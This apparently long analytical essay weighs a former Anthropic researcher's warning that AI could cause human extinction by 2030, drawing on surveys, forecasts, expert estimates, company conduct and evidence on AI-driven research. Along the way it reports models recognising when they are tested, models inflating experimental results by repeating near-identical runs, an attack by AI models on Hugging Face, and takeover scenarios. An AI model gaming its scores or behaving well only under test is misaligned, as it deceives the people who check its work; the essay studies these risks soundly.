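The median in the table's second row is twice as high as in the first, although the second outcome can't be more likely. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random, and the gap is bigger than chance would usually produce. People often find a disaster more believable when a question describes how it would happen. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate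 and came up with one when they read the question.

None of the questions was about extinction by 2030. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over a hundred years from October 2023, the risk before the end of 2029 is about 0.3%. The respondents' real figure might have been even lower, since their combined forecast was only a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

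But they underestimated the speed of at least some kinds of progress. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced that it had resolved one of these, Navier–Stokes, so someone might reasonably give higher odds for 2030 now than in 2023.

Researchers have probably become more worried since 2023. That year, 35% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. People can also want a slowdown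 for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Forecasts for 2030

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, ran a tournament whose questions included the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 169 participants were experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's later review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, describes most of the existential-risk forecasts for 2030 as "very low." According to Kauk, the experts' estimates of AI risk were roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

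The forecasts for 2030 were low partly because the participants didn't expect very capable AI by then. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book introduced Coxon to the idea of dangerous AI, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 1% is unlikely to put the chance that superintelligence will have killed everyone by then any higher.

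These forecasters, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

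The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had been settled by then, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risks. So the results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' AI timelines, but they don't show which group is right about the risk of extinction once powerful AI arrives.

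The institute has since asked about 2030 again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers that a panel of AI experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They considered a disaster in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's people to die within five years. The institute asked them to assume either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These were the median answers:

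| Progress up to 2030 | Disaster by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Everyone dying would count as this disaster, so an expert can't consistently think extinction is more likely than the disaster. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert therefore puts extinction by 2030 at 1% or less, which at most just meets the threshold in the strong reading of Coxon's claim. Experts who aren't sure that progress will be rapid would presumably give a lower overall figure.

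The panel isn't a sample of company staff, and it finished before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Its answers for 2030 also depend heavily on the speed of progress. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. People who work with unreleased models every day and think the rapid scenario is already under way could agree with the panel about everything else and still be much more frightened about 2030.

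Another recent study seems to contradict the panel. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the five years to late 2030. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to be catastrophic if current trends continued. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five.

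The difference comes largely from the word "catastrophic." In the MIT study it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A cyberattack on the banking system could qualify without killing anyone. The institute's disaster has to kill more than 800 million people, and extinction would kill about ten times that many. An expert could easily put the chance of a catastrophe as the MIT study defines it at 15%, the institute's disaster at 0.5% and extinction at 0.01%. Someone who reads only that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 might think those experts agree with Coxon, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

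### Why the answers differ so much

Much of the difference comes from who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted the first question in Grace's survey. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among Grace's researchers. The wording differed and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who attend an event about AI killing everyone are probably more worried about it than most.

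AI professionals are a self-selected group too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* studies a group of forecasters it likens to junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. In Grace's survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on a similar question.

It is less clear which group deserves more trust. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Perhaps the danger looks bigger once people understand it, or perhaps many of those who study it were worried to begin with, as with the safety researchers who backed Coxon.

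Learning more about AI risk doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk discussed their differences. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

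Grace's survey may also have a selection problem, because 85% of the people it reached didn't respond. In the most extreme case, none of them would have given a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and only 6% to 8% of everyone reached would have done so, compared with 38% to 51% of respondents. The true share is probably much higher than 6% to 8%. The invitation was vague about the subject, so people couldn't easily decide whether to respond based on their fear of AI, and the $50 reward gave unafraid people a reason to respond too. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between respondents and nonrespondents and found none that would change the results much.

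Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because of its subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions first and thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objects that asking for the probability of extinction makes extinction seem like a serious possibility.

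AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies to critics in its *FAQ* that people who completed it answered two of the four questions about outcomes like extinction, and that all four wordings got similar answers. This is a good reply to the worry that the result depends on one badly written sentence. But it doesn't answer Dietterich, because all four questions mention extinction. If mentioning it raises people's estimates, the answers to all four would be too high but still similar.

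Surveys can avoid this problem by letting researchers bring up extinction themselves. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and it wasn't among the ten most common answers.

Both results can be true. A researcher might see a 5% chance of extinction in the next century and worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In Grace's survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Still, someone who really expected a 5% chance of everyone dying would probably mention it. The answers to the open question suggest that many of the researchers who give a 5% estimate don't feel that risk the way Coxon and Hubinger seem to.

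People are also bad at judging small probabilities. Most of us have some feeling for the difference between 10% and 50%, but hardly any for the difference between 1% and 0.001%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may put 1% when asked for a percentage, because it looks like a small number.

The way a question is asked can change the answer enormously. Grace and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to the different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. For scale, 5% divided by a million is one in 20 million. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers, but they can still be influenced.

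Asking AI models doesn't help much either. In November 2026, Kauk put Grace's first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. But the models' answers aren't independent, because they learned from many of the same texts, which probably include the surveys. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

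### The estimates of prominent researchers

Well-known researchers' estimates get more attention than surveys but have most of the same problems. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, fairly complains that a p(doom) such as Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The article itself changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030," an example of how badly these estimates can be distorted when people repeat them.

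The best-known estimates come from people who don't run frontier AI companies, and they cover almost the whole range from zero to certainty:

| Researcher | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported in August 2026 | 10% to 20% | Extinction | Three decades |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | "Turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Yann LeCun | Listed in 2025 | Below 0.01% | "Doom" | None |
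| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Listed in 2025 | Above 95% | "Doom" | None |
| Nate Soares | 2025 | No number | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | None |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years |

The figures for LeCun and Yudkowsky come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects them from other lists and doesn't date the original remarks. It also warns that people define "doom" differently.

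Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They arguably understand how these systems learn as well as anyone, yet Hinton's estimate of the risk is at least a thousand times LeCun's, so technical expertise doesn't settle the question. When only one of the three is quoted as "the godfather of AI", the answer readers get depends on which one it is.

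Hinton's own estimate varies by source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the more familiar 10% to 20%. He may have given both figures on different occasions. In August 2026 he called such estimates a "wild guess," so some variation is unsurprising. He has become more worried about timing, however. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

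Bengio's 20% appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His estimate was for a catastrophic outcome, which may include disasters that most people would survive. Bengio also agreed to be named as a participant in Grace's survey, so the survey and the list of famous names are not entirely separate evidence.

LeCun, who spent years leading AI research at Meta, is the only one of the six whose estimate clearly conflicts with the strong reading of Coxon's claim. If he thinks the chance of doom ever happening is below 0.01%, he must also think the chance of it happening by 2030 is below 0.01%.

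Yudkowsky and Soares, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the other end. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim with no date. Someone who accepts it could still think extinction by 2030 unlikely if they expected superintelligence to take longer or governments to stop it.

Christiano's warning is the closest to Coxon's deadline. In September he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). According to Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," that is, by November 2029.

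He sounds more worried than he did in September, but he gave no number with either phrase. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, far above his older estimate of 10% to 20% for a deadly takeover, presumably because the 46% covers more kinds of bad future. Using the 46% to define "high risk" in 2026 would be a mistake.

A takeover also might not kill everyone. If Christiano thinks a takeover by November 2029 is 20% likely, a hypothetical figure, he would also have to see at least a 5% chance that it would kill everyone by the end of 2029 to put the risk of extinction by Coxon's deadline at 1%. He might well believe that, but he didn't say so in Toronto.

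## Do the builders mean what they say?

Many of the people building AI probably do fear that it could kill everyone. The fear predates their companies, and talking about it isn't obviously good for business. There is much less evidence for Coxon's further claim that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public, and most of that evidence is his own word.

Coxon wrote that the builders "earnestly believe" in the danger and that this was "not a marketing stunt." Both claims may be true, but the first doesn't guarantee the second, since a company can use a sincere belief in its advertising. The builders could also be sincere but wrong about the danger.

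### The marketing charge

In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) makes the usual case for doubt, calling apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, some of her followers wrote that they couldn't see what an industry gains by saying it is working towards human extinction.

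The builders could benefit from warning that AI might kill everyone. A machine that could outwit all of humanity could presumably also do useful work such as accounting, so investors who hear that its makers think it is that powerful may pay more for shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when Coxon posted. Politicians who hear the warning may write strict rules that giant companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. The builders also keep developing AI, which is strange if they think it might kill them.

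A company can advertise that its AI can do any job without saying that the AI is dangerous. Admitting that it has no plan for controlling the AI would be a terrible sales pitch, yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said roughly that about superintelligence. Anthropic's official response emphasized its strong safeguards, as one would expect from a company trying to reassure customers. The conflict between these two messages suggests that the builders' warnings are not marketing.

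The share sales don't fit the charge very well either. City AM described the warning as a problem for Anthropic's plans to go public, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to go public because of "everything happening with safety." This doesn't prove that nobody hoped to profit, since a stunt can backfire.

Some regulation would protect the companies from smaller competitors, but the rules that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for in November include a speed limit that would bind his own company. Coxon's temporary ban would go further and stop every company from improving its models, so he is unlikely to be proposing it to raise a company's value.

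Warnings also create legal trouble. Someone who sues over a harmful product usually has a stronger case if the maker knew about the danger, so a senior employee's post saying AI could kill everyone would be very useful to the plaintiff's lawyers. The law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed before they bought its shares. This is why companies going public list nearly everything that could go wrong. But a paragraph in the small print would be enough to get that protection.

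Coxon's finances don't suggest a stunt. He left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He does still have equity in OpenAI, so he would gain if fear made investors keener on AI in general. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a policy that would hurt its growth.

Coxon may have gained in other ways. Rosenberg (2026), in *What I learned from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic*, gives a communications expert's view that Coxon gave up a six-figure job but now has a "personal brand built around moral conscientiousness" and will have no shortage of offers. That is a real benefit, but he could hardly have counted on it, because most people who announce on X that they've quit their jobs don't become famous.

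### A fear older than the companies

The marketing charge is especially hard to reconcile with the dates, because people feared superintelligence before they had any AI products to sell. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the AI safety movement, traces the history in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026). In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in Wired for moratoria on whole fields of emerging technology. In 2002, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk." Thinkers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky came to see superintelligence as the greatest of these risks, and the field of AI safety grew out of their work. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

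Torres, who is critical of these thinkers, writes that they feared superintelligence but rejected moratoria because they desperately wanted it to build a utopia of digital people spread across the universe. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covered any event that would prevent such a future, so failing to develop the technology would itself count as a catastrophe.

If Torres is right, it makes sense that a person could fear AI and build it anyway, but the builders' motives become less comforting. Someone who wants the utopia as well as human survival has a reason to carry on even if stopping would be safer. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar accusation in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that some utilitarians inside the companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. They could be sincere about the risk and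 still be more willing to take it than almost anyone else.

An intellectual history can't show how many such people there are. Plenty of AI researchers have presumably never read Bostrom.

The fear also seems sincere to Nathan Lambert, an outside AI researcher who considers it exaggerated and thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to discuss. He has no doubt that Coxon means well. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) reports that he and his friends outside the big companies find that people there, especially at Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy." He thinks living in this environment distorts how they see technical progress.

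This supports the word "earnestly" but also gives a reason to doubt the belief itself. Researchers who hear about doom over lunch every day may come to believe in it partly because their colleagues do. But staff also see things that outsiders don't. Coxon told Axios that models noticing when someone is testing them, once science fiction, had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." That is a reasonable cause for worry, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

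### What the founders wrote in private

The best check on the builders' public statements would be what they wrote privately. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, produced some evidence of this kind.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Three months later he told Musk in an email that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first."

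Altman was already arguing for an AI project on these grounds when he had no AI customers or shareholders. That counts against the idea that he invented his fear later to sell ChatGPT. But he was writing to Musk, a rich man well known for fearing AI. In the lawsuit, Musk accuses Altman of preying on that concern to win his support, which would make the email a sales pitch too.

The email also doesn't fit Coxon's description of executives who hide their fear from the press, because Altman's public blog post in 2015 was more frightening than the email. He has since become calmer in public, saying in July 2026 that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone. He may have changed his mind, or he may have learned to "sound sensible," as Coxon would put it. The old email can't show which, though a frank private message from 2026 might.

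In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about a different fear. They said OpenAI's goal was partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and they worried that the structure Musk wanted could give him absolute control. People could survive under a dictator, so this isn't evidence that Sutskever and Brockman expected extinction. The executives who "express fear privately," in Coxon's phrase, may likewise be afraid of each other.

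Litigants also choose which documents to fight over, and Musk wanted ones that showed OpenAI betraying its original mission. The emails are a skewed sample of what a few founders thought roughly ten years ago, and neither of these two emails came from the people who now run Anthropic.

Coxon's report is nearly the only evidence of executives' private views in 2026. Axios' conversations with dozens of people inside the companies support it a little, as does Amodei's remark that the industry "lied" for too long about AI's risks, but neither shows what a named executive says in private. Coxon's account is plausible, since executives have lawyers and shareholders to consider when they speak publicly, but it would be stronger if he had named at least one executive.

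### Anthropic's founding argument

Altman argued in his email that someone would build dangerous AI anyway, so a better developer should build it first. People now associate this argument with Anthropic, but Altman was making it about Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and made much the same argument about all other developers, including OpenAI.

It is the main reply to people who say that nobody who feared AI would build it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic doesn't exist and that the superintelligence its rivals build has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Now add Anthropic, give it an even chance of getting there first, and suppose that its version would have only a 10% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk becomes

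0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

Anthropic has cut the risk by five percentage points, which comes to 400 million expected lives saved among the eight billion people alive. Its employees could therefore believe both that their product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and that their work has made the world safer.

So building AI is consistent with fearing it. However, the calculation assumes that Anthropic's arrival doesn't affect the other companies. A strong new competitor makes them hurry, and then Anthropic has to hurry too. If the rush raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if Anthropic had never existed. The break-even point is a one-third increase. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the worry is plausible.

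The argument also depends heavily on how reckless the rivals are. If their superintelligence would have a 12% chance of killing everyone, rather than 20%, adding Anthropic lowers the overall risk by only one percentage point, to 11%, and a rush that raises the risks by even a tenth cancels the benefit. Anthropic therefore has to judge its competitors fairly, and people whose careers depend on the answer are badly placed to do that. Coxon told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

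A bigger weakness is that the argument never gives anyone a reason to stop. It still works if Anthropic's AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone, as long as the rival's has a 70% chance.

A company that cared only about money could make the same argument for building AI that Anthropic makes, so the argument doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Continuing to build doesn't show that they're pretending to be afraid, either. What companies do when caution means giving something up is better evidence.

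### What the companies did

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause developing more capable models if it couldn't meet its own safety standards for them. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The founding argument can explain this. If a pause by Anthropic alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, a frightened company might refuse to pause, as a greedy one would. But if Anthropic couldn't make its next model safe, building it before a rival did might not prevent extinction, because Anthropic's own model could cause it. A company that took extinction seriously should want some point at which it would stop, whatever the others were doing. Amodei seems to agree, since he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. But that leaves the decision to the company's judgement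 at the time, when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

Dropping the commitment is therefore some evidence that Anthropic puts competition ahead of its fear, and weaker evidence that it was never afraid. Anthropic has done things that a purely cynical company probably wouldn't, such as promising outside evaluators ongoing access without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, organised a statement against his company, Anthropic. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist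 Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signatories were accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, which isn't the same as lying. A smoker can sincerely believe that smoking kills. In fact the accusation is most serious if Anthropic does believe its own warnings, because then it is knowingly doing something that it thinks could kill everyone. (The comparison is a little kind to Anthropic, since smokers mostly endanger themselves.)

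On 9 October, a month after Coxon's thread, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was part of the job and that the complaint was about how it was done. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

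The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company can punish an employee for breaking a confidentiality rule without objecting to the employee's aim of making AI safer. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI looks less serious about safety than its leaders claim, because executives who really thought AI might kill everyone should be slow to fire people who talk to outside inspectors.

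The dismissals matter more for interpreting the silence of other OpenAI staff. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they're right, a researcher who privately agrees with Coxon now has a strong reason not to say so, and silence is even weaker evidence that staff are calm. Their concern also fits Coxon's description of OpenAI as guarded.

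### Was the resignation a coordinated campaign?

Some critics accept that Coxon is sincere but think he and his allies planned the whole episode. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the marketing charge, because the supposed campaigners want to slow Anthropic down, while the supposed marketers want to sell shares in it.

Some of the publicity seems to have been planned. Lambert says that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. He also suspects, but doesn't claim to know, that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan beforehand and asked them to share the thread. On the same day, Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had encouraged Coxon to resign. Lambert calls all this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal to ask for such help. He doesn't think it was a mass political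 campaign, mainly because nobody involved knew how widely the thread would spread.

The most damaging report came from the outlet Pirate Wires on 24 September. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) is a copy of its post on the forum Free Republic. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. One said DEY. had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

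Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. Perhaps this was true when he said it, and DEY. started helping him later, once journalists from around the world were trying to reach him. He may also have meant that nobody was paying or directing him. But if DEY. booked Soares because of the thread before it was posted, the firm must have known it was coming. That detail depends on one anonymous source, so some caution is needed.

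In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before he entered the industry. Goertzel links him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Many of its members consider AI the greatest threat to the future. Goertzel writes that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, and that the house has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. He also repeats a claim that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation that provides much of the movement's funding, though he admits that the exact figure is "online gossip."

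According to Goertzel, the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, has for years advised bright young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. But Coxon spent about three years making models more capable, which would be a strange choice for an infiltrator trying to slow AI down.

According to Goertzel's history, Coxon had known since school about the argument that AI could cause human extinction. This contradicts the popular story of a programmer who was suddenly horrified by his own work. It also weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing, because if Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, he didn't make up the worry to promote an employer.

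Good publicity also can't explain most of the thread's success. paddo calculates that it had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, even though Leike had helped lead the company's work on controlling superintelligence, was far better known in the field, and left with a public complaint about safety. Lambert argues that people had been raising the alarm for years with little effect, and that events such as the Hugging Face attack made the public more receptive. Rosenberg credits the timing, just before the American midterm elections, and the fact that Coxon seemed more like an ordinary person than Musk or Altman.

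None of this decides whether AI's builders believe what Coxon says they believe. A public relations firm's booking an interview wouldn't explain why Hubinger thinks that AI might kill all humans. The campaign charge does bear on Coxon's honesty. If he misled people about who was helping him, that is a reason to trust him somewhat less on claims that only he has reported, chiefly his account of what executives say in private.

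## Could AI cause human extinction by 2030?

Nobody has ruled out AI killing everyone by 2030, but a lot would have to happen in three or four years. In the scenario that most worries Coxon and Hubinger, AI speeds up AI research enough to produce a superintelligence, which then pursues something its makers never intended, overcomes the people who try to stop it, and kills everyone. There is decent evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but much less that one could kill every human being, particularly by 2030.

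### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Self-improvement makes the 2030 deadline easier to meet only if each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last. Suppose the next generation takes twelve months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before because AI does more of the work. If companies started in December 2026, they would finish five generations in about 33 months, by September 2029. If each generation instead took 10% longer than the last because the easy improvements had run out, five would take about 73 months, until early 2033. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how many generations away superintelligence is.

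AI companies already use AI throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly integral to the work at leading developers, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. Google DeepMind's published figures show that AI writes over 75% of its production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

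Yet research as a whole had hardly sped up, if at all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

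AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its original time, so it runs about 1.4 times as fast. Making the coding instantaneous would barely improve on that. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would also have to speed up choosing the experiments, running them and interpreting the results. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

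The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with the report. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, including four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. AI now helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. But he did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

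Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress should slow down, and AI's help might have kept the lab's index rising steadily. AI would then be a major factor even though progress hadn't accelerated. The company also has reason to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview with a financial newspaper, especially when its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year. The report deserves more weight because it compares progress with a trend. Still, a finding from October 2026 can't rule out acceleration in 2027, and the share of heavily AI-written changes had just doubled in five months.

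The research group Epoch AI tested the harder part of the job directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a better way to train AI. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen it. Each got 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that run such experiments, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the tests and interpret the results itself.

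They did badly. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training much slower, and once Owen and Bye adjusted for that, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved nothing. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still couldn't match its results, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

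Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves some luck, so a useless method will occasionally get a good score. If it has a 1-in-10 chance of looking like an improvement on any one run, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in twenty runs. People therefore had to check everything the models reported, which uses up much of the time that automation should save.

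This is good evidence that AI couldn't yet run the research loop by itself, but it comes from one task, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

Epoch AI's broader measure supports their view of how fast AI is improving. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one scale, on which the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, up from the previous record of 169. That gain equals about four months' progress at the usual rate, and it put the model above the earlier trend. An OpenAI model roughly tied it the same month. Two strong models aren't enough to show that progress has permanently sped up, though, and nobody knows what score on the index would amount to superintelligence.

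In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

That gap would help explain how AI could resolve the Navier–Stokes problem and still fail Epoch AI's test. Mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research idea deserves six months of work. Inventing a training method lies somewhere in between, because each experiment produces a score, but the models gamed that score.

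In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. He may be right, but an AI could be bad at many things and still be good enough at AI research to start the self-improvement loop, and it could then work on its own weaknesses.

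In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the blogger Nathan Hamiel complains that the danger depends on "completely speculative technology that doesn't exist" and says there is no evidence today for a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement. He is roughly right about takeoff. But his objection is weaker than it sounds, because every warning about a future technology is about something that doesn't exist yet, and AI already does parts of the work that self-improvement requires.

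The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In the sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer." The most likely year and the median can be far apart. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years a 10% chance, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total chance reaches 50%.

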